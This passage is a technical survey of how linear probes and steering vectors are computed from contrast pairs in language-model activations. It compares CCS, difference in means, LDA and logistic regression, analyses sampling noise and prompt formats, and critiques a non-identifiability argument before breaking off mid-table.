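[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would have no consistency loss, but the confidence term adds 0.25. The consistency term is also necessary, because a probe that always outputs 0 would have no confidence loss.

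Burns and colleagues answered each question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and comparing the result with 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction corresponds to "true", so they tried both and reported the higher accuracy.

*Discovering latent knowledge in language models without supervision* (2022) tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model whose training had included most of the datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted so that they chose each option equally often, scored 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels scored 83.7%. The first principal component of the normalised differences scored 70.1%, 1.1 points below CCS. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) takes results of this kind to suggest that much of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the consistency loss may not be very important.

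The principal component works here because sᵢ changes sign from one question to the next, so subtracting the average leaves the variation due to truth in the difference vectors. However, the method could also find another property that differs between the two halves of a pair and changes sign in the same way. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that at least two directions can satisfy the CCS loss.

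The five methods use different information from the same pairs:

| Method | Labels | Pairing | Covariance | Most exposed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Yes | No | No | A shared unintended difference |
| First principal component | Optional | Yes | Of the difference vectors | A large unintended difference that varies between pairs |
| LDA | Yes | No | Within each class | Too few examples to estimate the covariance |
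| Logistic regression | Yes | No | Indirectly | Wrong labels, unusual examples near the boundary |
| CCS | No | Yes | No | Another property that differs within the pairs |

A shared unintended difference also affects LDA and logistic regression, because it helps them classify the training data.

### Why a perfect fit can mean little

LDA and logistic regression can fit the training data far more closely than a difference in means can. A probe classifies every training activation correctly if it solves the equations

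w · hᵢ + t = 1 for positive activations, −1 for negative ones

Each activation gives one equation, and there is one unknown per dimension, plus t. With 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, there are 1,000 equations and 4,097 unknowns. Unless the activations have an exact linear dependence, a solution exists for any set of labels, including random ones. Perfect separation of the training data is therefore not evidence that the labels correspond to anything in the model.

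For each of 36 behaviours, Braun recorded 500 positive and 500 negative activations from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the two groups overlapped considerably along the difference in means. They barely overlapped along the logistic regression directions and didn't overlap at all along the LDA directions. But Braun trained both classifiers on the same 1,000 activations that the plots show. Because each activation has 4,096 numbers, far more than the number of activations, a comparable separation could have appeared with random labels. The plots therefore don't establish that the model separates these behaviours along a line that the difference in means misses.

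The deviations of 1,000 activations from their two class means span at most 998 dimensions. In the remaining 3,098 or more dimensions, all the positive activations have identical coordinates, and so do all the negative ones. If the two means differ along a direction in those remaining dimensions, that direction separates the classes perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker show that their adjusted LDA approaches such a direction as λ goes to zero.

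The overlap along the difference in means is more informative. A direction normally separates its own training data better than new data, so groups that overlap even on the training data are unlikely to be well separated along that direction on new data. The ranking of behaviours may also be informative, since every behaviour had the same number of activations. Braun found that behaviours that were better separated along the difference in means also tended to be better separated along the logistic regression direction. The correlation with separation along the LDA direction wasn't statistically significant.

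Sadeghi and Becker also had fewer examples than dimensions, but they avoided the problem by measuring AUROC on texts that they hadn't used to compute the directions. Across truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the difference in means had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. The best adjusted directions, with λ near the average within-class variance per dimension, reached 0.96 to 0.98. Taking the covariance into account can therefore produce a much better probe, if the researcher doesn't rely completely on the estimated covariance.

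### Which directions steer best

Im and Li compared four ways of computing a steering vector: the difference in means, the first principal component of the difference vectors, the first principal component of all the activations, and a logistic regression classifier. They also proved that the difference in means minimises

average of ‖h⁺ − (h⁻ + v)‖²

No constant shift brings the negative activations closer, on average, to their positive partners than the mean difference does. This follows from a general fact about averages and holds for any set of pairs. But the result concerns distances between activations and doesn't directly predict what the model will write. If the pairs also share an unintended difference, the optimal shift includes it.

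Im and Li tested seven behaviours, including corrigibility, refusal and wealth-seeking, on Llama 2 7B Chat. On multiple-choice questions, the difference in means worked best for all seven, whether they added or subtracted the vector. For refusal, the average probability of the target answer was 87.5% with the vector added and 23.3% with it subtracted, a range of about 64 points. With the classifier, the range was about 30 points. With the principal component of the differences, the two figures were 64.5% and 63.0%, so reversing the vector made almost no difference.

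Im and Li's plots for corrigibility suggest why. The positive and negative activations differed along a direction almost at a right angle to the principal component, as in the example with formality. The classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the difference in means but was much shorter. Im and Li multiplied each vector by at most 3, which may not have been enough to make up for the difference in length. Part of the classifier's poor performance could therefore be due to the length of its vector, which a researcher can easily change.

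The results on open-ended questions were less one-sided. GPT-4 rated how strongly each response showed the target behaviour, and Im and Li compared the ratings after adding and after subtracting the vector. The difference in means had the largest effect for four behaviours, and the classifier for the other three. For corrigibility, the classifier changed the rating by 7.58 points and the difference in means by 2.28. The multiple-choice results also come from small samples, as all the reported accuracies are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 test questions per behaviour.

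Another of their tests shows a drawback of the difference in means. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer, adding the difference-in-means vector lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by between 7 and 53 percentage points, while adding the classifier's vector raised it for all seven. The theorem does not cover this case because it applies only to shifts that start from negative activations. The same shift can push an already positive activation well beyond those the model normally produces.

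### Detecting, steering and removing

The weights of a probe show how to read a property from the activations, which is different from how the activations change when the property changes. In the four-pair example, LDA gives the second number a weight of −4, although truth has no effect on that number. The weight is there to cancel formality. Multiplying the LDA direction by the within-class covariance undoes the adjustment:

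Σ_W (5, −4) = (9, 0)

This is again the direction in which true and false statements differ. Sadeghi and Becker use the same relationship to explain why a good probe may be a poor steering vector.

Suppose a researcher steers with the LDA direction and makes the vector just long enough to give the average false statement the same score as the average true one. That vector is about (2.4, −2.0), and it moves the false mean from (−2, 0) to (0.4, −2.0), while the true mean is at (2, 0). The probe gives both points a score of 10, but the later layers of the model receive different activations and may process them differently.

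Marks and Tegmark adjusted the length of their steering vectors in this way when they compared methods on Llama 2 models. They computed directions from true and false statements about the locations of cities, then used them to change the model's judgement of statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in means scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.13, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. The difference in means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons across models, training sets and directions of change, but the gap was usually much smaller in the larger model.

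They also computed directions from texts that ended in a likely or an unlikely word and were neither true nor false. As probes for truth, these directions did worse than chance on some datasets. Yet the difference in means from these texts scored 0.70 at making the 13-billion-parameter model treat false Spanish statements as true. This may be because true statements in the Spanish dataset were usually also more probable than false ones. A direction can therefore steer a model's answers about truth without being a reliable probe for truth.

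Sadeghi and Becker compared steering effects at equal side effects. For truthfulness, the directions with λ equal to the average within-class variance were excellent probes but had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, they had 76 to 100% of it. These comparisons used different texts for probing and steering. When Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts, the range for sentiment fell to 22 to 54%. But for truthfulness in the Gemma model, removing an instruction from the prompt weakened the difference in means so much that the probe direction steered 1.3 times as strongly as it did. Even in that case, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was.

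*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* gives a theoretical reason to prefer the difference in means. The 2026 paper assumes that the model computes a property as a weighted sum of its activations, with unknown weights r, so steering with v changes the sum by r · v. If the sum is higher on average for positive texts than for negative ones, then r · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) is positive, and steering with the difference in means always increases the sum. Steering with other directions may decrease it. In the example, a model with r = (1, 2) has a higher average sum for true statements, but steering it with (5, −4) changes the sum by 5 − 8 = −3.

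This worst case may be unrealistic, since a model with those weights would process formality as if it were truth. The theorem makes the difference in means a safe default when nothing is known about the later layers, but measuring those layers can lead to a better choice. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) trained probes using only the directions with the largest effects on later computation. These probes steered substantially better than ordinary ones, especially in early and middle layers, while their median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Most of the information that made the ordinary probes accurate was evidently available in directions that also influence the model.

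Steering shows that a push along a direction can change behaviour, but a large enough push may do so even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction. A stricter test removes the direction. For a vector u of length 1, the researcher replaces each activation h with

h − (u · h)u

and checks whether the behaviour becomes weaker. In the example, removing the difference in means leaves only the second number, which takes the same values for true and false statements, so no trace of truth remains. Removing the LDA direction leaves the two means 2.5 apart, compared with 4 before, and a classifier on what remains still gets six of the eight statements right. The better probe is the worse choice for removal.

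*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) applied the removal test to directions for capitulation, in which a model abandons its answer. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, even though the 0.632 direction scored clearly better than it did with shuffled labels. Removing a third direction, with a score of 0.778, made the model change its answer 4.8 percentage points less often. Three directions are too few to establish a threshold, and a failed removal doesn't prove that the information is unused, because the model may also encode it along other directions.

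## How many pairs a stable direction needs

A difference in means computed from a few pairs will change if the researcher replaces them with other pairs of the same kind. The changes come from noise specific to each pair, so they shrink as the number of pairs grows. How quickly they shrink depends on the size of the noise relative to what the pairs have in common.

### How averaging reduces noise

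Let m = c + b, the intended shift plus the shared unintended difference. This is the mean difference that an unlimited supply of pairs would give. The average of n difference vectors is

v = m + ē

where ē is the average of the n noise vectors. Its length falls in proportion to 1/√n and it is nearly at a right angle to m, so by Pythagoras the squared length of v is about ‖m‖² + E‖e‖²/n, where E‖e‖² is the expected squared length of one pair's noise. The cosine similarity between v and m is therefore

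cos(v, m) ≈ 1 / √(1 + R/n), where R = E‖e‖² / ‖m‖²

R measures the noise in a single pair relative to the mean difference, and the number of pairs needed to reach a given cosine is proportional to R.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves a related result for directions that separate examples of a concept from random examples. It keeps the concept examples fixed and draws N random ones. The total variance of the difference in means is then exactly the variance of the random examples divided by N. However, drawing more random examples does not reduce the noise in the concept examples, so a direction computed from 20 concept examples and a million random ones still has the noise of those 20.

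Pairing also reduces the noise. With every term summed over the entries of the activation,

E‖e‖² = var(h⁺) + var(h⁻) − 2 cov(h⁺, h⁻)

If the two halves of a pair share a topic, their activations tend to vary together, and this covariance cancels part of the variance in their difference. In the four-pair example of true and false statements, the variance is 10 in each group and the covariance is also 10, so the difference has no noise and a single pair gives the same direction as all four.

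### Estimating the noise from vector lengths

A typical difference vector has a squared length of about ‖m‖²(1 + R). A steering vector computed from several hundred pairs has a length close to ‖m‖. This gives a simple estimate:

R ≈ (length of a typical difference vector / length of the steering vector)² − 1

Braun measured this ratio of lengths for the 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, with 500 pairs each. It was near 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest. A ratio of 2 gives R = 3, and a ratio of 4 gives R = 15. The formula then predicts these cosines with m:

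| Number of pairs | R = 3 | R = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Reaching 0.95 takes about 28 pairs in the first case and 139 in the second. Reaching 0.99 takes about 150 and 740.

Braun also tested convergence directly by drawing random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs for each behaviour, 25 per size, and comparing their steering vectors with the one from all 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, which is close to what the formula predicts for R = 15. Braun used 250 pairs for the steering experiments.

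The 500-pair vector includes the pairs in each subset, so some of the agreement is automatic. Allowing for this, the expected cosine is

√((1 + R/500) / (1 + R/n))

For R = 15 and 100 pairs, this is 0.95 instead of 0.93, a small difference. The overlap matters more when the pairs have little in common. If they shared nothing, the direction from a subset of 100 would still have a cosine of √(100/500) = 0.45 with the direction from the full set. Braun's values of 0.9 are far above that, but a value of 0.5 would be almost meaningless.

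Comparing vectors from two sets of n pairs with no pair in common is a cleaner test. Their expected cosine is 1/(1 + R/n), which is zero for pure noise. Braun and colleagues report that vectors from 5 to 30 pairs vary widely, while the cosines between vectors from 200 to 500 pairs are above 0.99. For separate sets of 200 pairs, the formula gives about 0.99 at R = 3 but only 0.93 at R = 15, so overlap between the sets may also have raised the cosines they report.

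### Why instruction pairs converge faster

The convergence figures above are for pairs that end the same question with opposite answers. Braun's instruction pairs stop before the answer, and for most behaviours the vector from 10 of them had a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector. This implies an R of about 1 or less. When the prompts had both an instruction and an answer, the vectors converged more slowly, but the cosines were still above 0.8 for small subsets.

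This doesn't necessarily mean that instruction pairs give a better direction. All the pairs for a behaviour used the same two instructions, and only the question changed. For wealth-seeking, the positive instruction described someone who pursues wealth, and the negative one described someone who focuses on altruism and ethics. Every pair therefore contained the contrast between wealth and altruism, along with any differences in the length and tone of the instructions. All of this goes into b, which makes m longer and R smaller.

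Suppose the intended shift has length 1 and the noise has length 2, and b is at a right angle to c:

| Length of b | R | Cosine of a 10-pair average with m | Cosine of the same average with c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.31 |

The second direction is more stable, but it is a much worse estimate of the intended shift.

Other explanations are more favourable. Instructions may produce a larger intended shift, and stopping before the answer avoids the noise from randomised answer letters.

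Vectors from the seven prompt formats that Braun compared steered about equally well, so the faster convergence brought no visible benefit. But Braun tested all the vectors on questions in the standard format, which may have favoured vectors trained on that format. Using several different instructions on each side would slow convergence but should bring the final direction closer to the intended one.

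### Agreement between pairs predicts steering success

Directional agreement between the difference vectors and their average is closely related to R. If all the difference vectors have the same length, this agreement equals the length of the average divided by their shared length. Ratios of 2 and 4 therefore correspond to directional agreements of 0.5 and 0.25. Braun found that the distribution of lengths had a single peak and a similar relative spread for each behaviour, so treating the lengths as equal is a reasonable approximation.

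Among the 36 behaviours, those with higher directional agreement tended to have larger steering effects and fewer test prompts on which steering backfired. Braun computed the agreement on 250 pairs and tested steering on 500 other questions. Vectors for the more steerable behaviours also converged faster, but this isn't independent evidence, because convergence speed and directional agreement both depend on R.

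Vector length may explain part of the correlation with effect size. The individual difference vectors had broadly similar lengths across behaviours, so when they pointed in different directions, they partly cancelled and their average was shorter. Braun added this average without rescaling it, so the vector for a behaviour with a ratio of 4 was about half as long as the vector for one with a ratio of 2. The correlation with backfiring is more convincing, because shortening a vector doesn't normally reverse its effect.

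Braun's other predictor is the discriminability index d′, which measures how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √((var⁺ + var⁻) / 2)

The means and variances describe the activations' positions along the direction. In the four-pair example, the means are 2 and −2 and both variances are 5, so d′ = 4/√5 ≈ 1.8. Directional agreement is perfect, but the two groups overlap because formality varies between pairs and not within them. In Braun's data, directional agreement and d′ were correlated, and a higher d′ also predicted larger effects and fewer backfires.

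*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends these results to six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and to 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Steerability is the slope of the logit difference against steering strength, and its correlation with directional agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 across the models. A signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups, correlated slightly more strongly with steerability overall, at 0.69 to 0.82. This ratio resembles 1/R, but it includes variation that pairing would cancel.

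Both correlations remained strong after controlling for the dataset or the layer. On the persona datasets, the full ratio predicted steerability better than the squared length of the steering vector alone for five of the six models, so length isn't the whole explanation.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of public figures, and used GPT-4.1 to score its open-ended answers. They found no relationship between the separation of the positive and negative examples and the average score after steering (the correlation was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero).

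This doesn't directly contradict the other results. Bas and Novak measured the size of the difference without dividing it by the noise, so their measure is neither R nor d′. They also used the score after steering rather than the change it caused, so a trait the model already showed could score well even if the vector did little. Still, the positive results all come from multiple-choice questions, and it is unclear whether directional agreement predicts steering in free text.

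Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples. For a vegan persona, vectors from small training sets worked best at low steering strengths, while those from larger sets could be used at higher strengths. The measured difference between positive and negative examples became smaller as the training set grew. The noise formula can explain both findings. The average of n pairs has length

‖v‖ ≈ ‖m‖ √(1 + R/n)

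At R = 15, a 10-pair average is about 1.6 times as long as m, and the extra length is noise. Raising the steering strength amplifies this noise along with the intended push. Adding pairs reduces the noise without weakening the push, so the researcher can steer harder before the text deteriorates.

### Why steering sometimes backfires

An *anti-steerable sample* is a test prompt on which steering moves the model away from the intended behaviour. For example, the logit difference might fall from −2 to −2.4 when the vector should have raised it. Tan and colleagues first reported such cases, in 40 datasets and two models. In several datasets, almost half of the prompts were anti-steerable.

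Braun and colleagues found that about a third of all test prompts were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. The share ranged from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours. For the six most steerable behaviours, it was between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on the prompt format. For the six least steerable ones, it was about half, and with some formats the average effect was negative.

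*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) uses the term differently, for prompts on which steering has little effect. These were about a quarter of the prompts it tested. Raising the steering strength to 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, but the resulting text was often incoherent or off topic. These figures aren't comparable with the shares of prompts on which steering had the opposite effect.

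Collecting more pairs would probably not prevent many of these failures. Even at R = 15, a vector from 250 pairs has a cosine of 0.97 with the vector that unlimited pairs would give. If steering fails on half of the prompts, the problem is probably the direction the average converges to.

Braun argues that the model may not represent some behaviours as a single direction. The right shift might depend on the context, or the representation might be curved, so that no fixed vector works for every prompt. This would explain why steering tends to work poorly when directional agreement is low, and why behaviours that were hard to steer with one prompt format were usually hard to steer with the others.

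Agreement can also be low when a single direction exists. Suppose each difference vector is c plus or minus a letter difference that is perpendicular to c and 3.9 times as long. The directional agreement is only about 0.25, but the average over equal numbers of the two letters is exactly c. This may partly explain why Braun's instruction prompts, which stopped before the answer letter, had much higher agreement.

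*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* supports a similar point with a synthetic experiment. The artificial activations combined one target direction with 20 to 120 other active features. Only the target's strength differed on average between the positive and negative examples, so a single correct direction always existed. Directional agreement still varied, and it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely the average matched the correct direction. Steering may therefore fail even when a correct direction exists, because the average misses it.

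In that experiment, though, the pairs shared no unintended difference, so the average could miss the target only because 400 pairs weren't enough to remove the noise. Sampling noise can't be the main problem in Braun's data, because the vectors there had nearly converged. The experiment weakens the inference that low agreement means a direction is missing, but it doesn't explain Braun's anti-steerable samples.

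Tan and colleagues point to the answer bias that remained after they balanced their training pairs. In some datasets, much of the variation between prompts depended on whether the positive answer was A or B, or "Yes" or "No". A vector that mainly pushes towards "Yes" would steer towards the positive answer when that answer is "Yes" and away from it when it is "No". If each were the positive answer half the time, about half of the prompts would be anti-steerable. In other datasets, the answer format explained little of the variation.

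They also raise the possibility that a dataset combines several behaviours which the model represents separately. In some datasets, the steering effects formed two clusters, one of which was sometimes negative. Each cluster might have its own usable direction, and the average of the two directions might suit neither cluster. A researcher could test this by grouping similar difference vectors, computing a steering vector for each group, and checking whether these vectors work better on new prompts than the overall average.

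Braun's results for individual prompts suggest that the failures depend partly on the vector. The correlations between formats were much weaker for individual prompts than for behaviours, and some were negative. If a behaviour's representation made certain questions impossible to steer, those questions should fail with every format. The results fit an answer bias that differs between vectors. They also fit Braun's explanation, since the vector from each format might approximate a curved representation in a different place. The available evidence isn't enough to choose between these explanations, and different ones may apply to different behaviours.

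### Testing a probe direction by resampling

The direction of a trained probe also depends on the sample, and this can be hard to see when accuracy is high. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six areas of morality on OLMo-2 1B, with 32 pairs per area. The activations have 2,048 dimensions, so each probe had 2,049 parameters, which were fitted to only 64 examples. All six probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, although the test sets had only 8 pairs each.

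Reblitz-Richardson checked the directions with a *bootstrap*, which means drawing 32 pairs from the original 32 with replacement, so that some repeat and others are left out, and then training the probe again. Reblitz-Richardson did this 200 times for each area and layer and measured the cosine between each new direction and the original. A direction counted as stable if the mean cosine was above 0.8.

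In the first six layers, the mean cosines were mostly between 0.74 and 0.80, just below the threshold. In the remaining ten, almost all the directions passed. The direction for sanctity was stable in 13 of the 16 layers and the one for care in 10.

These cosines look more reassuring than they are, because every pair in a bootstrap sample also helped to determine the original direction. For a difference in means, the expected cosine is about

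√((1 + R/n) / (1 + 2R/n))

Even if the pairs had nothing in common, the bootstrap cosine would be √(1/2) = 0.71. A bootstrap cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.66 with the direction that unlimited pairs would give. The formula is only a rough guide here because Reblitz-Richardson used trained classifiers, but it suggests that 0.8 is a lenient threshold and that the early-layer directions may be very noisy.

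The six moral directions still contain some signal. They came from separate sets of pairs, yet their average cosine with one another was between 0.22 and 0.27 at every layer, which independent noise wouldn't produce. The average for six non-moral properties, such as tense and topic, was 0.013.

Training a separate probe on each half of the pairs would give a result that is easier to interpret, because the expected cosine between the two probes is zero for pure noise. But each probe would have only 16 pairs, so the result would understate the stability of a probe trained on all 32.

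### Steering vectors from a single example

A single pair can be enough for steering even if its difference vector is a poor estimate of m. The vector is m + e, so on average it moves an activation as far along m as the mean of a thousand pairs does. It also adds the noise e, which is 1.7 times as long as m at R = 3 and 3.9 times as long at R = 15. Steering can still work if the later layers respond weakly to e, which may be why subtracting "Hate" from "Love" was effective, but a strong response will change the output in unintended ways. A researcher can't separate m from e with only one pair.

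Another approach is to optimise a vector on a single example. The researcher adds a vector to the model's activations and adjusts its entries until the model produces the desired output, without changing the model's weights. Since the vector isn't an average of differences, the formula for sampling noise doesn't apply.

*One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) uses this approach to reduce hallucinations in models that process both images and text. The method selects one informative example from a large training set, optimises a vector on it, and adds the vector to the activations of all the image tokens. The same vector consistently improved results on inputs it hadn't been trained on.

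Training a vector on one example still requires other data. The researcher needs a large dataset to choose the example from, and a poor choice could give a vector that works only on similar inputs. Many different vectors can produce the desired output on one prompt, so the researcher also has to test the vector on other prompts to find out whether it generalises.

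## When rewording the pairs changes the steering vector

With enough pairs in one format, a steering vector converges on a direction. Putting the same questions in another format may produce a different direction, because the pairs in each format share an unintended difference b that averaging over pairs doesn't remove. To measure how much this matters, Braun and colleagues computed seven steering vectors from the same questions for each of 36 behaviours.

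### Seven formats for the same questions

The formats combine three components:

- an answer at the end of the prompt, which shows the behaviour in the positive prompt and its opposite in the negative one
- an instruction at the start that encourages or discourages the behaviour
- five example questions with answers that show the behaviour or its opposite

Each of the three components can be included or omitted, which gives eight combinations. Omitting all three would make the positive and negative prompts identical, so seven remain. For corrigibility, the positive prompt with all three components contains an instruction to accept neutral changes to the model's goals, five questions with consenting answers, and a sixth question followed by the letter of the consenting option.

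Braun and colleagues built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others in Llama 2 7B Chat. The test questions never included instructions or examples. Every format raised the logit difference on average across the 36 behaviours, and none was consistently the best. For the six behaviours easiest to steer, Braun and colleagues report mean increases between 2.12 and 3.15.

Depending on the format, 29% to 43% of questions also moved the wrong way. The formats were therefore only roughly equal. Each was tested on 18,000 questions, so a gap of 14 percentage points is unlikely to be chance.

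The vectors themselves differed much more:

| Formats compared | Comparisons | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Both end with an answer | 6 | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Both end with an answer and also have an instruction or examples | 3 of those 6 | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| Both stop before the answer | 3 | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| All formats | 21 | 0.07 to 0.86 |

Sampling noise explains little of this. Even for a noisy behaviour with R = 15, two vectors computed from separate sets of 250 pairs of the same kind should have a cosine similarity of about 0.94.

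### Before and after the answer token

Some formats take the activation just before the model answers, and others take it at an answer already in the text. Braun and colleagues suggest that vectors from the two groups differ because the model is choosing an answer in the first group and continuing after one in the second. The table partly supports this. The lowest cosine within a group is 0.25, so the lowest overall, 0.07, must come from comparing formats from different groups.

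But the vectors also differ between formats within each group. The three formats that stop before the answer use the activation at the same token of the same question, yet the cosines between their vectors never exceed 0.44. Adding an instruction or examples to the plain answer format doesn't change the final token or its position, but it can lower the cosine to 0.25. The reading position therefore explains the most extreme differences, and the rest of the prompt explains much of the remainder.

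Suppose two vectors share a part of length 1, and each also has a part of its own, of length β, at a right angle to everything else. Their cosine is then

1 / (1 + β²)

At a cosine of 0.86, each vector's separate part is 0.4 times as long as the shared part. This ratio rises to 1.7 at a cosine of 0.25 and 3.6 at 0.07.

### How nearly perpendicular vectors can steer alike

The vectors may share a useful component, and the rest of each may be harmless. For example, (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.1, but they have exactly the same effect if the later layers respond only to the first number.

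*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost perpendicular. This requires at least one of the vectors to be long, because their dot product, which equals the cosine times the two lengths, has to stay near 1 for the reading to be correct. If both lengths are close to 1, the directions have to be close as well. A steering vector can have any length, so a low cosine with the useful direction doesn't imply a weak push along it.

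Alternatively, the model may have several ways to produce the same output, so two vectors could have no useful component in common and still cause the same behaviour through different computations. The measure may also be too coarse to distinguish the vectors. Suppose one vector changes the logit difference by +3 on one question and −1 on another, and a second vector does the reverse. Both have an average effect of +1 and fail on half of the questions, but their effects have opposite signs on each question.

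Two tests would help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Effects on individual prompts | Steering after removing the shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Shared component, harmless extras | Nearly the same | Stops |
| Several routes | The same or different | Continues |
| Coarse measure | Different, with similar averages | Could go either way |

The effects of Braun's formats were highly correlated across behaviours, often above 0.8, but much less so across individual prompts, where the format with only the five examples correlated negatively with many of the others. The logit difference involves no random sampling of text, so this isn't measurement noise. The parts that the vectors don't share therefore change which questions steering helps, a change that the average effect doesn't show.

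The high correlation across behaviours is also weaker evidence of similar vectors than it looks. Some behaviours are easier to steer than others, and any reasonable set of vectors will do better on those.

A shared component could still produce much of the average effect. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared three refusal vectors computed in different ways: a difference in means, a vector trained to make the desired responses more likely, and one trained to prefer them over undesired responses. The cosines between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. The researchers then looked for the *circuit* that carries each vector's effect, meaning the connections between model components that matter most for the steered output. About 10% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect.

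The circuits of the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more. Chance would give at most about 15%, because the largest circuits compared contained about that share of all connections. A circuit that Cheng and colleagues found with one vector also transmitted most of the effect of another, while random circuits of twice the size transmitted less than 10%.

Shared circuits make entirely separate routes unlikely in this case, but two different directions can still affect the same component differently. Cheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence from the vectors' entries. They could set 85 to 96% of the entries to zero and keep most of the steering effect, and the three methods agreed on a small set of important entries. This is consistent with a shared component, although they compared vectors computed by different methods, not vectors from differently worded prompts.

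*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also provides some support for several routes, finding that more than one direction can control refusal. However, perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent, because pushing along one can change how strongly later layers represent the other. The paper's stricter criterion, representational independence, requires that removing one direction leave the other's representation unchanged throughout the network. Two perpendicular steering vectors that fail this criterion may act through the same route.

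*From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes truth in Gemma-2-9B with up to five perpendicular axes. The difference in means has a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the first axis and essentially zero with the others. The procedure evidently forced those other axes to be perpendicular to the difference in means, because the cosines are around a billionth, while random directions in a space of that size would typically give 0.01 or 0.02. The zeros therefore aren't evidence about the model, although the paper treats the cosines as confirmation that the difference in means captures only one facet of truth.

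The vectors from the seven formats seem most likely to share a component that moves the average and to have separate components that help on some questions and hurt on others. Removing the shared component from all seven vectors and retesting them would show how much of the average effect depends on it.

### The non-identifiability argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath draw a stronger conclusion from vectors that steer alike. They argue that steering vectors are *non-identifiable*, meaning that infinitely many different directions produce the same outputs, so behaviour can't reveal which one represents a concept. Their argument needs three premises:

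1. Small pushes have proportional effects. Adding αv to an activation changes the logits by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the activation.
2. Some directions have no effect. There is a nonzero vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, and all such vectors form the null space of J.
3. The same v₀ works for every prompt.

Therefore, adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves the logits unchanged. The algebra is correct, so the result holds for real models if the premises do.

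The premise that a push's effect is proportional to its size is reasonable for small pushes. Venkatesh and Kurapath defend it for larger ones by showing that trait scores for v and for v plus a random perpendicular vector stay close up to α = 3. This doesn't test proportionality, because the two score curves could bend in the same way and still stay close.

The null space is more doubtful. None of the stated assumptions (that the model is smooth, that the prompts are varied and that steering can affect the output at all) implies that J has one. J has one row per vocabulary token and one column per activation entry. In both models that means more than 100,000 rows and only 2,048 or 4,096 columns, so its shape doesn't force any direction to have no effect. Many directions may have weak effects, but a weak effect becomes noticeable when the push is large enough.

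They estimate the size of the null space from activations on 200 prompts. They count the directions along which these activations vary appreciably (57 to 63 in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen 2.5 3B) and treat all others as inert. However, 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions this method would count at least 95% of the directions as inert for any model. The reported fractions are also wrong by the paper's own formula. A count of 57 out of 4,096 leaves 98.6% of the directions inert, not 94.3%, and the published values fit a space of 1,000 dimensions.

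More importantly, the method measures the directions in which activations vary, while the argument is about the directions the later layers respond to. A model might respond strongly to steering along a direction that ordinary text never produces. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge they haven't verified that the two kinds of null space coincide.

The hardest requirement to meet is that one v₀ works for every prompt, because J changes with the prompt. For example, both models rescale the final activation to a standard length before computing the logits, so a push that only lengthens this activation has no effect, but the direction of that push differs between prompts. If the Llama model responded to 59 directions on each prompt, and those directions were unrelated across prompts, 70 prompts would be enough to rule out every candidate for v₀. A common null space exists only if the directions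 a model responds to overlap heavily across prompts, and the experiments don't measure this overlap.

The most direct evidence is a test on the logits. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered with v, then added a perpendicular vector of the same length and measured how far the next-token logits moved. If the added vector were in the null space, the further movement would be zero. The table gives the smallest and largest ratio for each model:

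| Model and trait | Movement from v | Further movement from the perpendicular vector | Ratio |
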